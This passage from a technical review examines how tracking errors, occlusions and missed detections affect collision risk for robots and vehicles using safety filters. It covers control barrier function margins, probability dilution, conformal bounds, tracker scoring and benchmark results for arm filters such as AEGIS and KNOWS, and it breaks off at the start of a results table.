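Paudel and colleagues tested the model on LA-CATER, a set of computer-generated videos in which cones cover and carry other objects. The model returned reappearing objects to their original slots after 86% of occlusions, compared with 32% for SlotContrast, which it builds on. It was 4.1 points less accurate than RAM at locating hidden objects.

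These results are encouraging for robots that work around cups, drawers and hands, but they aren't enough for a safety system. The videos contain simple shapes, the static-camera score covers only 183 reappearances, and one in seven returning objects still failed to regain its slot. The model could give the filter another possible position to avoid, with an enlarged region covering the cases where the model is wrong.

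*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tests object permanence in general-purpose robot policies. The robot watches an object disappear in one of several places and then has to retrieve it. The object doesn't move to another place while hidden, so the test measures memory more than the prediction of hidden motion. A policy that passes could still fail to avoid a glass that someone moves behind a box.

### How quickly a track forms when an object appears

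An object that the tracker matches to its old track can affect the filter immediately, while one given a new track may first have to pass the tracker's trial period.

The racing system faced such a case at a track in Abu Dhabi. The car ahead suddenly braked at 7 m/s², and the car running the system moved sideways to overtake it. This revealed a third car, standing still, which the braking car had hidden. The system first detected the stationary car about 52 m ahead, and its estimate of that car's speed fell to almost zero within the next two updates. The first position estimate was wrong by 29 cm along the track and 83 cm across it, the largest errors in the test.

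In a separate test with a stopped car in plain view, the system took 150 ms after the first detection to confirm the track. The racing car, travelling at nearly 60 m/s, covered about 9 m in that time. The estimated speed of the stopped car was still 6.6 m/s, and approached zero after 350 ms, when only one second remained before a collision.

The system starts each new track at the racing car's own speed, because cars in a race usually travel at similar speeds. A stopped car therefore appears at first not to be getting closer. For a mobile robot, it would be safer to assume at first that a new object is approaching.

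At 60 m/s, a car would reach an obstacle 52 m ahead in 0.87 seconds and would have to brake at about 35 m/s² to stop in time. Steering around the obstacle is the realistic option, but the system would still need a track of it within a few hundred milliseconds.

### Obstacles that no sensor has seen

No tracker can estimate the position of a person who has been behind a shelf the whole time. The Santa Monica collision described in a later section involved a road user hidden in this way. A planner can still account for such people by treating the edge of the visible area as a place where someone might emerge at any moment.

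#### The speed limit for a worst-case person

The strictest approach assumes that a person stands just out of sight and will walk straight towards the robot at full speed. The speed formula from the previous section then applies, with the distance to the corner as the available distance. For a robot that brakes at 2 m/s² with a delay of 200 ms, and a person walking at 1.6 m/s, the limits are:

| Distance to the corner | Highest safe speed |
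|---|---|
| 2 m | 1.27 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.59 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.17 m/s |
| 0.32 m | 0 |

The robot has to stop 32 cm before the corner and can never pass it. The main objection to worst-case planning is that a robot that plans for every person who might be hidden may be unable to do its job in a building full of shelves and doors.

A somewhat weaker assumption often solves the problem. Suppose that the person walks straight across the robot's path instead of towards it, and that there is a gap of width w between the shelf and the path. The person becomes visible at the shelf and needs w / v_h seconds to cross the gap. The robot must either stop before the crossing point or have its whole length L past it by then. One of these is always possible at a steady speed v if:

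T + v / 2a + L / v ≤ w / v_h

Here T is the robot's delay and a is its deceleration. For a robot 80 cm long and a gap of 2 m, any steady speed from 1.0 to 3.2 m/s satisfies the condition. Below 1.0 m/s, the robot spends too long in front of the opening. If the gap is narrower than about 1.75 m, no steady speed works. Driving farther from the shelf can help more than driving slowly, because it gives both the robot and the person more room.

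#### Limits based on risk

Another reply to the objection is to accept a small, stated probability of collision. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of this kind for cars. It simulates many drives past an obstruction, with pedestrians appearing at random times, and records how often the car gets through safely from each combination of position and speed. The car can then look up these safety probabilities in a table while driving.

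The controller then works much like a control barrier function. In place of the distance to an obstacle, it uses the difference between the safety probability Ψ and the required minimum, 1 − ε:

rate of change of Ψ ≥ −η × (Ψ − (1 − ε))

If the minimum is 90%, the current probability is 85% and η is 0.2 per second, the probability must rise by at least one percentage point per second. The controller finds the acceleration closest to the planned one that achieves this, which usually means slowing down. It leaves the plan unchanged while the probability is above the minimum.

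The method was tested in a driving simulator with a parked truck that hides pedestrians crossing at 1 m/s. The table shows the travel time and the share of 50 runs without a collision for three starting points.

| Controller | 180 m away, 2 m/s | 120 m away, 6 m/s | 60 m away, 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based limit | 98%, 26.9 s | 98%, 23.5 s | 100%, 11.2 s |
| Brakes whenever any hidden risk exists | 100%, 55.5 s | 98%, 31.4 s | 98%, 22.6 s |
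| Plans for a worst-case hidden pedestrian | 94%, 38.3 s | 90%, 29.2 s | 82%, 27.5 s |
| Follows a set speed | 100%, 32.7 s | 74%, 9.3 s | 90%, 14.9 s |

The risk-based controller was much faster than the cautious ones and had a similar safety record, but 50 runs are too few to establish a low collision rate. One collision in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to 9%, and none in 50 with a rate of up to 6%. Hitting a pedestrian at one in 50 obstructed crossings would be unacceptable on a real road, so ε would have to be far smaller than the 5% or 10% used in these tests. A smaller ε might eliminate much of the gain in speed.

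The probabilities came from simulations that used the same pedestrian behaviour as the controller's test. On a real street, the number of people behind a truck depends on the time of day and whether a school is nearby. If pedestrians are rarer in the simulations than on the street, the controller drives too fast and its stated safety probability is wrong.

The worst-case planner collided in up to 18% of runs, although in theory it should have been the safest. Wang, Jia and colleagues attribute some of these collisions to an inaccurate model of the car's motion. A worst-case guarantee holds only if the assumptions about the robot's own braking and steering are also correct.

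#### Seeing from another position

A second viewpoint can let a robot track an obstacle normally even when its own sensors can't see it. In a factory or kitchen, this may be a camera on the opposite wall. On the road, vehicles could send each other what their sensors detect.

Wang, Xie and colleagues estimated the benefit using traffic recordings from four Chinese cities and from Waymo. For each pair of road users, they calculated a risk that increases with relative speed and decreases with the square of the distance, then added it up over the time one was hidden from the other. A long stay in a blind spot can therefore score as high as a brief near miss.

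In simulations of data sharing between vehicles, connecting half of them left the average risk for the 10% of road users at highest risk at 65 to 82% of its original level. Connecting 90% lowered it to 16 to 42%. Risk falls slowly at first because both the vehicle that sees the hidden road user and the one that needs the warning must be connected. When unconnected vehicles could also receive warnings, connecting 25% of vehicles worked better than connecting 75% did when they could not.

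At one merging lane, about a quarter of the risk remained even with every vehicle connected, because some vehicles were out of everyone's view. The simulation assumed that messages arrive instantly. In practice, a position sent by another vehicle arrives late, so the receiving vehicle has to correct for the delay as it would for a late measurement from its own sensors.

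## How tracking error becomes collision risk

A safety filter normally treats the tracked position as exact. If the position is off by 3 cm, the arm may pass 3 cm closer to a glass than the designer intended. It would then still miss the glass if the planned clearance was 4 cm, but hit it if the clearance was 2 cm. Designers can assume a maximum error and keep enough distance to cover it, or estimate how likely large errors are and accept a small probability of collision.

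### A margin for bounded errors

Suppose that the measured position is never off by more than e, that the estimate is t old, and that the obstacle moves no faster than v. The true gap can then be smaller than the estimated gap by up to:

e + v × t

A control barrier function (CBF) adds another error if its constraint leaves out the obstacle's velocity. The filter limits the arm's approach speed to α × h, where h is the gap minus the required clearance. When h reaches zero, the filter stops the arm, but a glass sliding towards it keeps closing the gap. Once h is negative, the filter makes the arm back away, faster the further h falls. The gap stops shrinking when the arm retreats as fast as the glass approaches, which happens at:

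h = −v / α

With a gain α of 10 per second, the gap can fall 5 mm below the required clearance for a glass moving at 50 mm/s, and 160 mm below it for a person walking at 1.6 m/s. A higher gain reduces this shortfall but makes the filter more sensitive to noise. An error of 1 cm in the gap changes the permitted speed by 10 cm/s at a gain of 10 per second, and by 50 cm/s at a gain of 50 per second.

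The errors add up, so the filter needs a total margin of:

e + v × (t + 1/α)

Leaving out the obstacle's velocity therefore loses as much distance as an extra delay of 1/α, here 100 ms. The table assumes a position error of 2 cm and an estimate up to 250 ms old.

| Part of the margin | Glass at 5 cm/s | Person at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Position error | 2 cm | 2 cm |
| Movement since the measurement | 1.3 cm | 40 cm |
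| Velocity missing from the constraint | 0.5 cm | 16 cm |
| Total | 3.8 cm | 58 cm |

A clearance of 4 cm just covers the glass but is far too small for a person.

The thesis *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* includes the missing term for the obstacle's motion in its CBF condition. If the filter includes this term and the tracker predicts the obstacle's current position, the error in the estimated velocity replaces v in the formula. With a velocity error of 10 cm/s, the margin for the person falls to 5.5 cm, plus an allowance for acceleration. The margin for the glass rises to 5.5 cm because the velocity error is twice the glass's speed.

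The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The limits on e, t and v hold at every control step, and e includes errors in the obstacle's size.
- The robot follows velocity commands immediately and can retreat as fast as the obstacle approaches. Otherwise it also needs its stopping distance.
- A track exists and belongs to the right object. No margin helps if the filter has no constraint for the obstacle.

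During an occlusion, t keeps growing. After two seconds, the margin is 12.5 cm for the glass and 3.4 m for the person.

New measurements can also make the estimate jump. If h appears to be 1 cm and the next measurement puts the glass 3 cm closer, h drops to −2 cm even though the arm obeyed the filter throughout. According to the thesis, obeying a constraint based on the old observation doesn't guarantee safety under the new one. The designer has to check for this at each update or add a margin. The combined margin covers these jumps if its assumed limits are correct.

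### Barrier functions that allow for measurement error

A fixed margin covers errors in distance, but an error in position also makes the filter miscalculate the direction away from an object. If the estimated centre of a glass is 5 cm from the gripper and the true centre is 5 cm to the side of the estimate, the calculated direction is off by 45°. A fast command in that direction can do more harm than a slow one.

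Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, developed a constraint that accounts for both effects:

estimated rate of change of h − ε × (L_f + L_α + L_g × ‖u‖) ≥ −α × h

Here ε is the largest possible error in the estimated state, and ‖u‖ is the size of the command. Each of the three constants limits how quickly one part of the calculation can change as the state changes: L_f for the motion without any command, L_α for the term α × h, and L_g for the effect of the command. The constraint is stricter for larger commands because L_g is multiplied by ‖u‖.

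In the simplest case, an arm moves straight towards a stationary glass. L_f and L_g are then zero and L_α is 10 per second, so the permitted speed is 10 × (h − ε). With an estimated h of 2 cm and an error ε of up to 1 cm, the arm may approach at 10 cm/s instead of 20 cm/s, which has the same effect as adding 1 cm to the clearance.

Dean and colleagues prove that h never becomes negative if the controller satisfies this constraint throughout the safe region. The proof requires an accurate model of the robot's motion and an error bound that holds for every measurement. It also assumes that each measurement determines the state uniquely, which is false when something hides the obstacle.

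The tolerable error depends on the situation. A command that satisfies the constraint exists if ε is smaller than at least one of two values:

- the size of the command's effect on h, divided by L_g
- the rate of change of h without a command plus α × h, divided by L_f + L_α

Below the first value, the filter can still predict accurately enough which way a command will change h. Below the second, the robot stays safe without any command. The calculation assumes commands can be any size, so a real robot with weak motors may tolerate less error.

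Finding ε for a learned perception model is hard because the proof requires an error bound that holds for every image, while machine learning research usually measures average error. Dean and colleagues connect the bound to the training data, which must be densest where the tolerable error is smallest.

In a simulated test of the method, a model trained on 800 camera images estimated a Segway's position and tilt. A standard control barrier function let the Segway leave its safe range, but the robust version kept it inside. The largest estimation error in the robust run was 0.201, slightly above the assumed bound of 0.2, so the safety guarantee didn't strictly apply.

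#### When no command satisfies the constraint

If the error is too large, the optimisation may have no solution. Designers therefore often add a slack variable, which lets the filter violate the constraint with a large penalty. The robot then always receives a command, but the guarantee doesn't apply while the slack is positive.

Positive slack is a useful warning, but it doesn't prove that every available command is unsafe. According to the thesis on reachability-based safety, the usual quadratic penalty leaves a small violation whenever the constraint is active, even if some command would fully satisfy the constraint.

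An error above ε is harder to notice because the optimisation still finds a solution with zero slack and the filter appears to be working normally.

#### Robust filters in 2026

*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compares several newer approaches. Filters that calculate the constraint at the estimated state and tighten it by an extra term tend to allow collisions when errors are large. Others require a command that is safe for every state the robot could be in. If an obstacle is straight ahead and might be slightly to the left or right, no single steering command leads away from both positions, so the robot hesitates.

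Their DMR-CBF combines the two approaches. It uses the worst case for the part of the constraint that doesn't depend on the command, but calculates the command's effect from the estimate alone. Once the filter has chosen a command, a calculation can confirm that it is safe for every possible state. A command that fails this check may still be safe, but its safety isn't guaranteed.

The learned version, NMR-CBF, replaces the worst-case calculation with a small neural network and has no formal guarantee. The network learns to imitate the DMR-CBF, then trains on simulated runs with penalties for both collisions and unnecessary corrections.

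Rober and colleagues tested the filters on a simulated quadrotor flying past an obstacle with a radius of 25 cm. The table shows the results of 1,000 runs per filter at an error setting of 0.3. In a simpler test, that setting meant position errors of up to 30 cm in each direction.

| Filter | Unsafe runs | Runs out of time | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBF | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
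| R-CBF-QP, which adapts its extra term | 15.7% | 0% | 0.54 ms |
| Duality CBF, which covers every possible state | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| DMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| NMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

Finding zero unsafe runs in 1,000 is compatible with a true unsafe rate of up to 0.3%. The comparison didn't include Dean and colleagues' original method, which Rober and colleagues say is difficult or impossible to apply to some systems when errors are large.

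They also tested a four-legged robot that underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%, with an added sideways error of 15 cm. The robot collided in three of ten trials with a standard CBF and in none with the NMR-CBF, although no collisions in ten trials is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26%. The filter's error bound was set to cover both errors, so the test doesn't show what happens when the bound is too small.

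The obstacles in all these tests were stationary, and the errors were in the robot's own position. *Safety-Critical Output-Feedback Control of Mobile Robots* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends robust guarantees to moving obstacles. The method uses measured distances to the visible surfaces and needs a sufficient safety margin. It also assumes that obstacles are convex and more than twice the required distance apart, conditions that objects on a crowded kitchen table would often not meet.

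### Collision probability and dilution

Tracking errors often have no practical upper limit, or one so large that a robot allowing for it could hardly move. A safety system can instead calculate a probability of collision from the tracker's uncertainty, but the result can be misleading when the uncertainty is large.

Suppose that a robot and a person are about to pass each other. The tracker estimates that their centres will be 0.5 m apart, and they collide if the true distance is less than 0.2 m, their combined radius. If the error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the collision probability in one dimension is:

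P = Φ((0.2 − 0.5) / σ) − Φ((−0.2 − 0.5) / σ)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. The last column of the table gives the estimated distance below which a more cautious rule would stop the robot.

| Standard deviation | Collision probability | Cautious rule stops below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.1% | 0.4 m |
| 0.3 m | 15% | 0.8 m |
| 1 m | 14% | 2.2 m |
| 3 m | 5% | 6.2 m |

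The collision probability peaks at about 19% for a standard deviation of 0.5 m, then falls as the standard deviation grows, because a very uncertain estimate puts most of the probability at distances where the two would miss each other widely. A robot that stops only above 10% would therefore stop with a standard deviation of 1 m but continue with one of 3 m, even though the greater uncertainty doesn't make the encounter safer.

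Satellite operators know this effect as probability dilution. In *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) trace it to false confidence, a general problem with using probabilities to describe uncertainty about a fixed fact. They prove that for every such method, there are some false statements to which it is very likely to assign a high probability.

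In the robot example, suppose the robot and the person are on a direct collision course, but σ is 3 m. Whatever distance the tracker reports, the calculated collision probability can't exceed 5.3%. The calculation therefore gives at least a 94.7% probability to the false conclusion that they will miss each other.

Balch and colleagues recommend acting whenever the regions of uncertainty around two satellites overlap. The cautious rule in the table is a one-dimensional version of this. It stops the robot if the estimated distance is less than 0.2 m plus two standard deviations (2σ). If the robot really is on a collision course, the rule stops it at least 95% of the time, whatever the value of σ.

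#### Replies to the theorem

Bayesian statisticians can defend the original calculation because, if true passing distances vary as widely as it assumes, about 5% of the encounters rated at 5% will end in a collision. But a robot that stops only when the probability reaches 10% would not stop for any of these encounters, including those that end in a collision. The Bayesian probability describes how often encounters end in a collision, while Balch and colleagues limit how often the robot fails to act when it is on a collision course.

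Another reply is that the calculation leaves out useful information. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) notes that the standard satellite calculation corresponds to a flat prior, which treats all positions as equally likely before any measurement. A robot often has more information than that. In a corridor that limits the passing distance to 1 m on either side, for example, the collision probability with σ = 3 m is about 20% instead of 5%. The extra information helps only if it is correct.

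Operators can also use very low thresholds. Balch and colleagues report that a NASA group monitors encounters with a collision probability above 1 in 10 million and treats those above 0.044% as high risk. For two satellites estimated to hit each other exactly, with equal uncertainty in both directions, the standard two-dimensional calculation gives:

P = 1 − exp(−R² / 2σ²)

If R is the combined radius, the probability falls below 0.044% once σ is more than 34 times R, and below 1 in 10 million once σ is about 2,200 times R. A lower threshold therefore raises the σ at which the probability falls below it, but doesn't prevent this from happening.

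Under the cautious rule with σ = 3 m, a robot would stop for everyone estimated to pass within 6.2 m, so it could hardly work near people. The rule also relies on a correct σ. If the tracker reports 0.1 m when the true value is 0.3 m, the rule can miss more than a quarter of the encounters in which the robot and the person only just touch.

### Chance constraints and conformal prediction

A chance constraint limits the probability that the true gap is smaller than the required clearance. If errors follow a normal distribution, this becomes a larger margin:

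estimated gap ≥ clearance + z × σ

For a probability of 1%, z is 2.33, so a standard deviation of 5 cm adds 11.6 cm to the required gap. A larger σ always requires a larger gap, so this form avoids dilution. It treats every position beyond the boundary as unsafe, whereas the collision probability counts only positions that overlap the robot.

A 20 Hz loop takes 1,200 control steps a minute, so if errors were independent, a 1% chance of violation at each step would make a violation within that minute almost certain. Real errors often persist from one step to the next, which makes the probability over the minute harder to calculate. Dividing the 1% by 1,200 keeps that probability at or below 1% for any dependence between steps. This raises z to 4.3 and the margin to 22 cm. The margin then depends on very rare errors, which the normal distribution often describes poorly.

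Conformal prediction avoids assuming a particular distribution. The designer records the tracker's errors in a set of calibration runs and uses one of the largest as the bound:

1. In each of n runs, measure the largest distance between the tracked and the true position.
2. Sort these n errors from smallest to largest.
3. For a permitted failure rate δ, take the error at position (n + 1) × (1 − δ), rounded up.

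With 199 runs and δ = 5%, the bound is the 190th smallest error. The largest error in a new run then has at least a 95% chance of staying within that bound. A 99% bound needs at least 99 runs, and a 99.9% bound at least 999.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the new run could have appeared anywhere among the calibration runs without changing the statistics. Single frames from one video don't meet this condition because their errors are related, so the procedure uses whole runs.

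Both methods are less reliable when an object is occluded. A glass moving at 20 cm/s when it disappears behind a box may be 20 cm further along a second later, or it may have stopped just after it disappeared. A single normal distribution fitted to these two outcomes is centred 10 cm along, where the glass is unlikely to be.

A conformal bound averages over easy and difficult cases. Suppose a designer calibrates on 1,000 separate moments, and the error is below 2 cm in 970 of them and above 10 cm in the other 30, when the object is hidden. The 95% bound is then below 2 cm. It can hold 97% of the time overall and still fail in every occlusion. Separate bounds for different occlusion durations would fix this, but each needs enough calibration data and another sensor that can measure the hidden object's true position.

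The safety filter can also invalidate its own calibration, because it changes how the arm moves and therefore how often the arm blocks the camera. Calibration runs should use the same filter and margin as the finished system.

### Misses that share a cause

Many risk estimates assume that missed detections are independent. Zhang, Chong and Youcef-Toumi (2023), in *How Does Perception Affect Safety*, calculate the probability that a robot detects a hand too late to avoid hitting it:

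P = (1 − recall)^m

Recall is the share of frames in which the detector finds the hand. The number of chances to detect it, m, is the distance available before the robot has to respond divided by how much closer the hand and robot get while the detector processes one frame, rounded down.

Suppose that a gripper and a hand have 30 cm between them and approach each other at 1 m/s. If the robot takes 100 ms to respond, 20 cm remain for detection. With 90% recall, the formula gives:

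| Processing time | Position error | Chances to detect the hand | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 ms | none | 5 | 0.001% |
| 40 ms | 5 cm | 3 | 0.1% |
| 80 ms | none | 2 | 1% |

According to this formula, doubling the processing time raises the risk a thousandfold. A slower detector would need a recall of 99.7% to match the faster one.

Zhang and colleagues calculate the position error from the overlap between the detected and true boxes. Their formula uses the radius of the hand as the side length of its box. A box around the whole hand has sides twice as long, so the same overlap allows twice the error.

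The 1 in 100,000 probability of missing all five frames assumes that the misses are independent. If they all share one cause, such as glare, a transparent object or the robot's own arm, a detector that misses the first frame will also miss the other four. The probability of missing all five can then be as high as 1 in 10.

Suppose, as an intermediate case, that a detector can't find the hand at all in 5% of encounters and finds it in 94.7% of frames in the rest. Its average recall is still 90%, but it misses all five frames in about 5% of encounters, 5,000 times as often as the formula predicts.

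More frames per second help against random misses but barely help when the same cause makes the detector miss an object in frame after frame. A second camera at another angle can help with glare or an arm blocking the view, and a different kind of sensor can help with transparent objects. Developers should measure how often and for how long a detector loses an object completely, since average recall can't distinguish random misses from sustained ones.

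### Why tracking scores can rank trackers differently

Standard tracking scores also average over many frames and objects. MOTA adds up missed objects, false objects and identity switches, divides the total by the number of true objects in all frames, and subtracts the result from 1. IDF1 measures how consistently each object keeps the right identity. HOTA, the score used in the earlier comparison of trackers, combines detection accuracy and identity consistency.

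Suppose two trackers follow ten people for 100 frames. Tracker A loses each of five distant people for ten frames. Tracker B loses one person for 20 frames in a row while that person walks into the robot's path. Neither tracker makes any other errors.

| | Tracker A | Tracker B |
|---|---|---|
| MOTA | 95.0 | 98.0 |
| IDF1 | 97.4 | 99.0 |
| HOTA | 95.1 | 98.2 |
| Time without a track of the person in the robot's path, at 20 Hz | none | 1 s |

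Tracker B wins on all three scores, but the person can walk 1.6 m while the filter has no track of them.

Tracking scores can hide position errors in the same way. Tests commonly accept a box as correct if its overlap with the true box (IoU) is at least 0.5. For a person 50 cm wide, that allows a sideways error of up to about 17 cm. HOTA also checks stricter overlaps, but it averages the results across all thresholds. Conversely, an identity switch between two parked pallets lowers the scores but doesn't affect a filter that keeps the robot away from both.

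Velocity errors also affect collision risk. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) reviews systems that use roadside sensors to detect near misses between road users. It describes how a system can do well on detection benchmarks even when occlusions, identity switches and clock errors make its tracks too unstable for detecting near misses.

One common measure of danger is time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. With a gap of 5 m and a closing speed of 1 m/s, it is 5 seconds. If the estimated speed is off by up to 0.5 m/s, the result can range from 3.3 to 10 seconds. Salah and colleagues recommend smoothing tracks with a Kalman filter or similar method before calculating such measures. Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. It is available only after the event, so it can help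 engineers find dangerous junctions but can't be used to trigger braking.

#### Measures that include the robot's response

Planner-aware measures give weight to errors that change the robot's motion. An evaluator can run the planner once with the tracked objects and once with the true ones, then compare the two paths or check the first path against the true positions. In the example above, the path would probably stay the same if the tracker lost the distant people, but losing the nearby person would lead to a path through that person.

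The result depends on the planner, because a very cautious planner can hide tracking errors and one that ignores other road users makes every tracker look equally good. A difference between paths isn't always dangerous, since a false track may only cause an unnecessary stop.

Zhang and colleagues use the formula for missed detections to calculate an average collision probability over many distances, speeds and directions. They tested a method that runs the detector mainly on the area around the object's last known position. It was slightly less accurate but up to 30% faster, and for one detector it lowered the average collision probability by 13.5%. Choosing by accuracy alone would have meant accepting the higher calculated collision probability. But the calculation assumes that misses are independent, so it probably overstates the benefit of processing more frames.

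The most direct measure of collision risk is the number of collisions in simulation or on a real robot. This count reflects timing and the robot's reactions, but many runs are needed when collisions are rare.

### Planned collisions with detected objects

Better tracking prevents a collision only if the robot responds correctly to what it detects. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined this for four learned driving planners that turn sensor data directly into a planned path. They compared the plans with the recorded movements of other road users in nuScenes, a public dataset of real driving.

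Between 7.4% and 8.1% of the plans led to a collision, which the study defines as coming within 1 m of a road user or other object. The planners had detected the object involved in 71% to 85% of these cases, depending on the planner, and missed it in 10.6% to 20.7%. The remaining cases involved objects such as debris, which the nuScenes detection test doesn't evaluate.

Tracking was not necessarily accurate in the 71% to 85% of cases, because the analysis counts an object as detected if its estimated centre is within 2 m of the true one, and an error of just over 1 m is enough to hide a violation of the 1 m limit. The group also includes cases in which the planner wrongly predicted the object's movement. The cars never drove these paths, and two of the planners normally apply a further collision check that the analysis left out.

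Xiong and colleagues also checked each plan against the planner's own predictions of where other road users would be. This simple check found a conflict in 45% to 61% of the planned collisions. In about half of the cases, therefore, the planner chose a path that its own predictions showed to be dangerous. A safety filter using the same predictions could have intervened.

They also tested the rule in a driving simulator, using scenarios designed to be dangerous. One of the planners, UniAD, braked to a stop when the predicted conflict was large enough.

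| Other vehicle | Collisions with UniAD alone | Collisions with the braking rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 36.6% | 1.4% |
| Approaching from the side | 70.0% | 16.8% |
| Approaching head-on | 85.2% | 81.6% |

UniAD's own estimates were enough to prevent almost all collisions with stationary vehicles, but the rule barely helped against oncoming vehicles. A learned monitor that reads UniAD's internal data reduced collisions with oncoming vehicles to 43.6%, so the internal data contained useful information missing from the predicted positions.

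## Experiments with trackers in safety filters for robot arms

Since late 2025, several groups have added safety filters to robot arms run by VLA models and counted how often the arms still hit something. Most used versions of the same simulated benchmark, so filters that locate an obstacle once can be compared with filters that keep updating its position.

### AEGIS and SafeLIBERO

AEGIS, which Hu and colleagues published in December 2025, locates one obstacle at the start of a task and keeps the gripper away from that position. To test it, they built SafeLIBERO by adding obstacles to LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms. In one task, the arm has to move a bowl from a stove to a plate without disturbing the obstacle. The obstacle is close to the object the arm has to grasp at Level I, and further away but in the arm's path at Level II. The benchmark has 32 scenes in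 four suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long). Each scene runs 50 times with slightly different object positions, giving 1,600 episodes.

An episode counts as a collision if the obstacle moves. The VLA model π0.5 avoided collisions in 18.7% of episodes on its own and in 77.9% with the AEGIS filter. Its task success also rose, from 50.9% to 68.1%, partly because an obstacle that the arm knocks over can land on the object the arm is supposed to grasp. The filter's calculation took 0.36 ms on average.

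Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if the two fitted ellipsoids fully enclose the gripper and the obstacle. The arm still disturbed the obstacle in 22% of episodes, which they attribute to errors before the filter runs and to parts of the arm that the filter doesn't cover. Before the filter runs, the vision-language model may name the wrong object, or the detector may mark the wrong part of the image. To remove noise, the software also discards the fifth of the depth points farthest from the centre, which can leave the ellipsoid smaller than the object. In the episodes that Hu and colleagues plotted, h, which measures the distance to the fitted ellipsoid, stayed positive throughout. But h can be positive while the arm hits a part of the obstacle that sticks out of the ellipsoid.

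Three later studies reran AEGIS under different conditions. Agarwal replaced the vision-language model that names the obstacle. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, gave the filter the correct obstacle, let the gripper rotate and used a different test for collisions. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* used only 320 episodes. The table shows the share of episodes without a collision.

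| Study | π0.5 without a filter | π0.5 with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 18.7% | 77.9% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | 23.1% | 73.0% |
| Agarwal | 16.6% | 69.3% |
| *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair* | – | 64.7% |

AEGIS prevents most collisions in every study that also reports an unfiltered result, but its score varies by 13 percentage points between studies. Small differences between filters from separate papers are therefore weak evidence that one filter is better. Even within one paper, a small difference can be due to chance. For example, the route-guided filter avoided collisions in 69.1% of episodes, only 14 episodes more than AEGIS.

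The obstacles in the original SafeLIBERO stand still unless something hits them. Two groups added moving obstacles in 2026 to test filters that track them.

### KNOWS: segmentation at every control step

Park and colleagues call their filter KNOWS. At the start of a task, a segmentation model called YOLOE marks every movable object in the image, and software fits an ellipsoid to each one. The ellipsoids then keep the same size and shape, but at every control step YOLOE processes the new image and the system moves each ellipsoid to the current centre of its object.

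When the arm blocks the camera's view of an object, the system keeps the object's track at its last known position. To prevent identity switches, it compares the colours of each marked object with those it recorded earlier.

KNOWS treats every object as an obstacle except the one the arm is supposed to approach. It identifies that object from the VLA model's attention, weights that show how strongly the model draws on each part of the image. If no object clearly stands out, the filter avoids them all, including the target.

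Park and colleagues added a Level III to SafeLIBERO, in which the obstacle moves in a straight line for 1.5 seconds and then stops. They compared KNOWS with a filter modelled on AEGIS, which places one ellipsoid at the start and never moves it. The table shows how often the arm collided at Level III, with 200 episodes per suite and method.

| Suite | No filter | Fixed obstacle | KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|
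| Spatial | 84.5% | 62.0% | 29.0% |
| Object | 48.5% | 50.0% | 14.0% |
| Goal | 90.0% | 90.5% | 30.5% |
| Long | 82.0% | 80.5% | 34.0% |
| Average | 76.3% | 70.8% | 26.9% |

Outside the Spatial suite, the filter gave almost no protection when it used a fixed obstacle position, because it steered the arm around a place the obstacle had already left. Updating the position reduced the average collision rate from 71% to 27%. The share of episodes in which the arm completed its task without a collision rose from 26% to 56%.

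When the obstacles stood still, KNOWS did worse than the fixed filter in seven of eight comparisons. Averaged over Levels I and II, it collided in 27.4% of episodes, against 20.8% for the fixed filter. The gap was largest in the Long suite at Level II, where KNOWS collided in 39.5% of episodes and the fixed filter in 14.0%.

This comparison favours the fixed filter, which received the obstacle's exact outline from the simulator, while KNOWS relied on YOLOE and also had to identify the target object. Some of its extra collisions may come from errors in these two steps rather than from updating the positions. With moving obstacles, KNOWS did much better despite the same disadvantages.

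#### Whether it fits into a 50 ms step

KNOWS takes an average of 49.3 ms per control step. Segmentation takes 19.3 ms, locating the objects in the depth image 9.1 ms, identifying the target 9.4 ms and solving the quadratic program 11.4 ms. At 20 Hz, each step lasts 50 ms, which leaves an average margin of 0.7 ms.

With an average this close to the limit, frames only slightly slower than average would exceed it. Park and colleagues measured 200 steps but report neither the spread nor the maximum. If the times were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 ms, for example, 44% of the steps would take longer than 50 ms. Obstacles near a real robot keep moving when a command is late, whereas a simulator can pause until the command arrives.

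The VLA model also ran alone on a second graphics card. It takes 243 ms to produce a chunk of eight actions, or about 30 ms per action. If a single processor ran everything in sequence, each step would take about 80 ms, and the loop would run at 12.5 Hz instead of 20 Hz. Park and colleagues suggest a lighter segmentation model or smaller images to reduce the load.

### The multi-link shield: optical flow every fifth step

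Agarwal's filter, the multi-link shield, follows a single hazard with optical flow and updates the hazard's position every fifth control step. It protects the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper, while AEGIS and KNOWS protect only the gripper. On the static scenes of SafeLIBERO, protecting the additional links reduced the collision rate from 31.3% to 25.2%.

Agarwal tested the shield in six conditions with 624 episodes each. In the three escape conditions, the hazard slides 50, 150 or 300 mm and then stops. In the shuttle condition, it moves back and forth over 300 mm, and in the orbit condition, it follows a circle with a 25 mm radius. The hazard always moves at 50 mm/s. The table shows the collision rates.

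| Condition | No filter | AEGIS | Multi-link shield |
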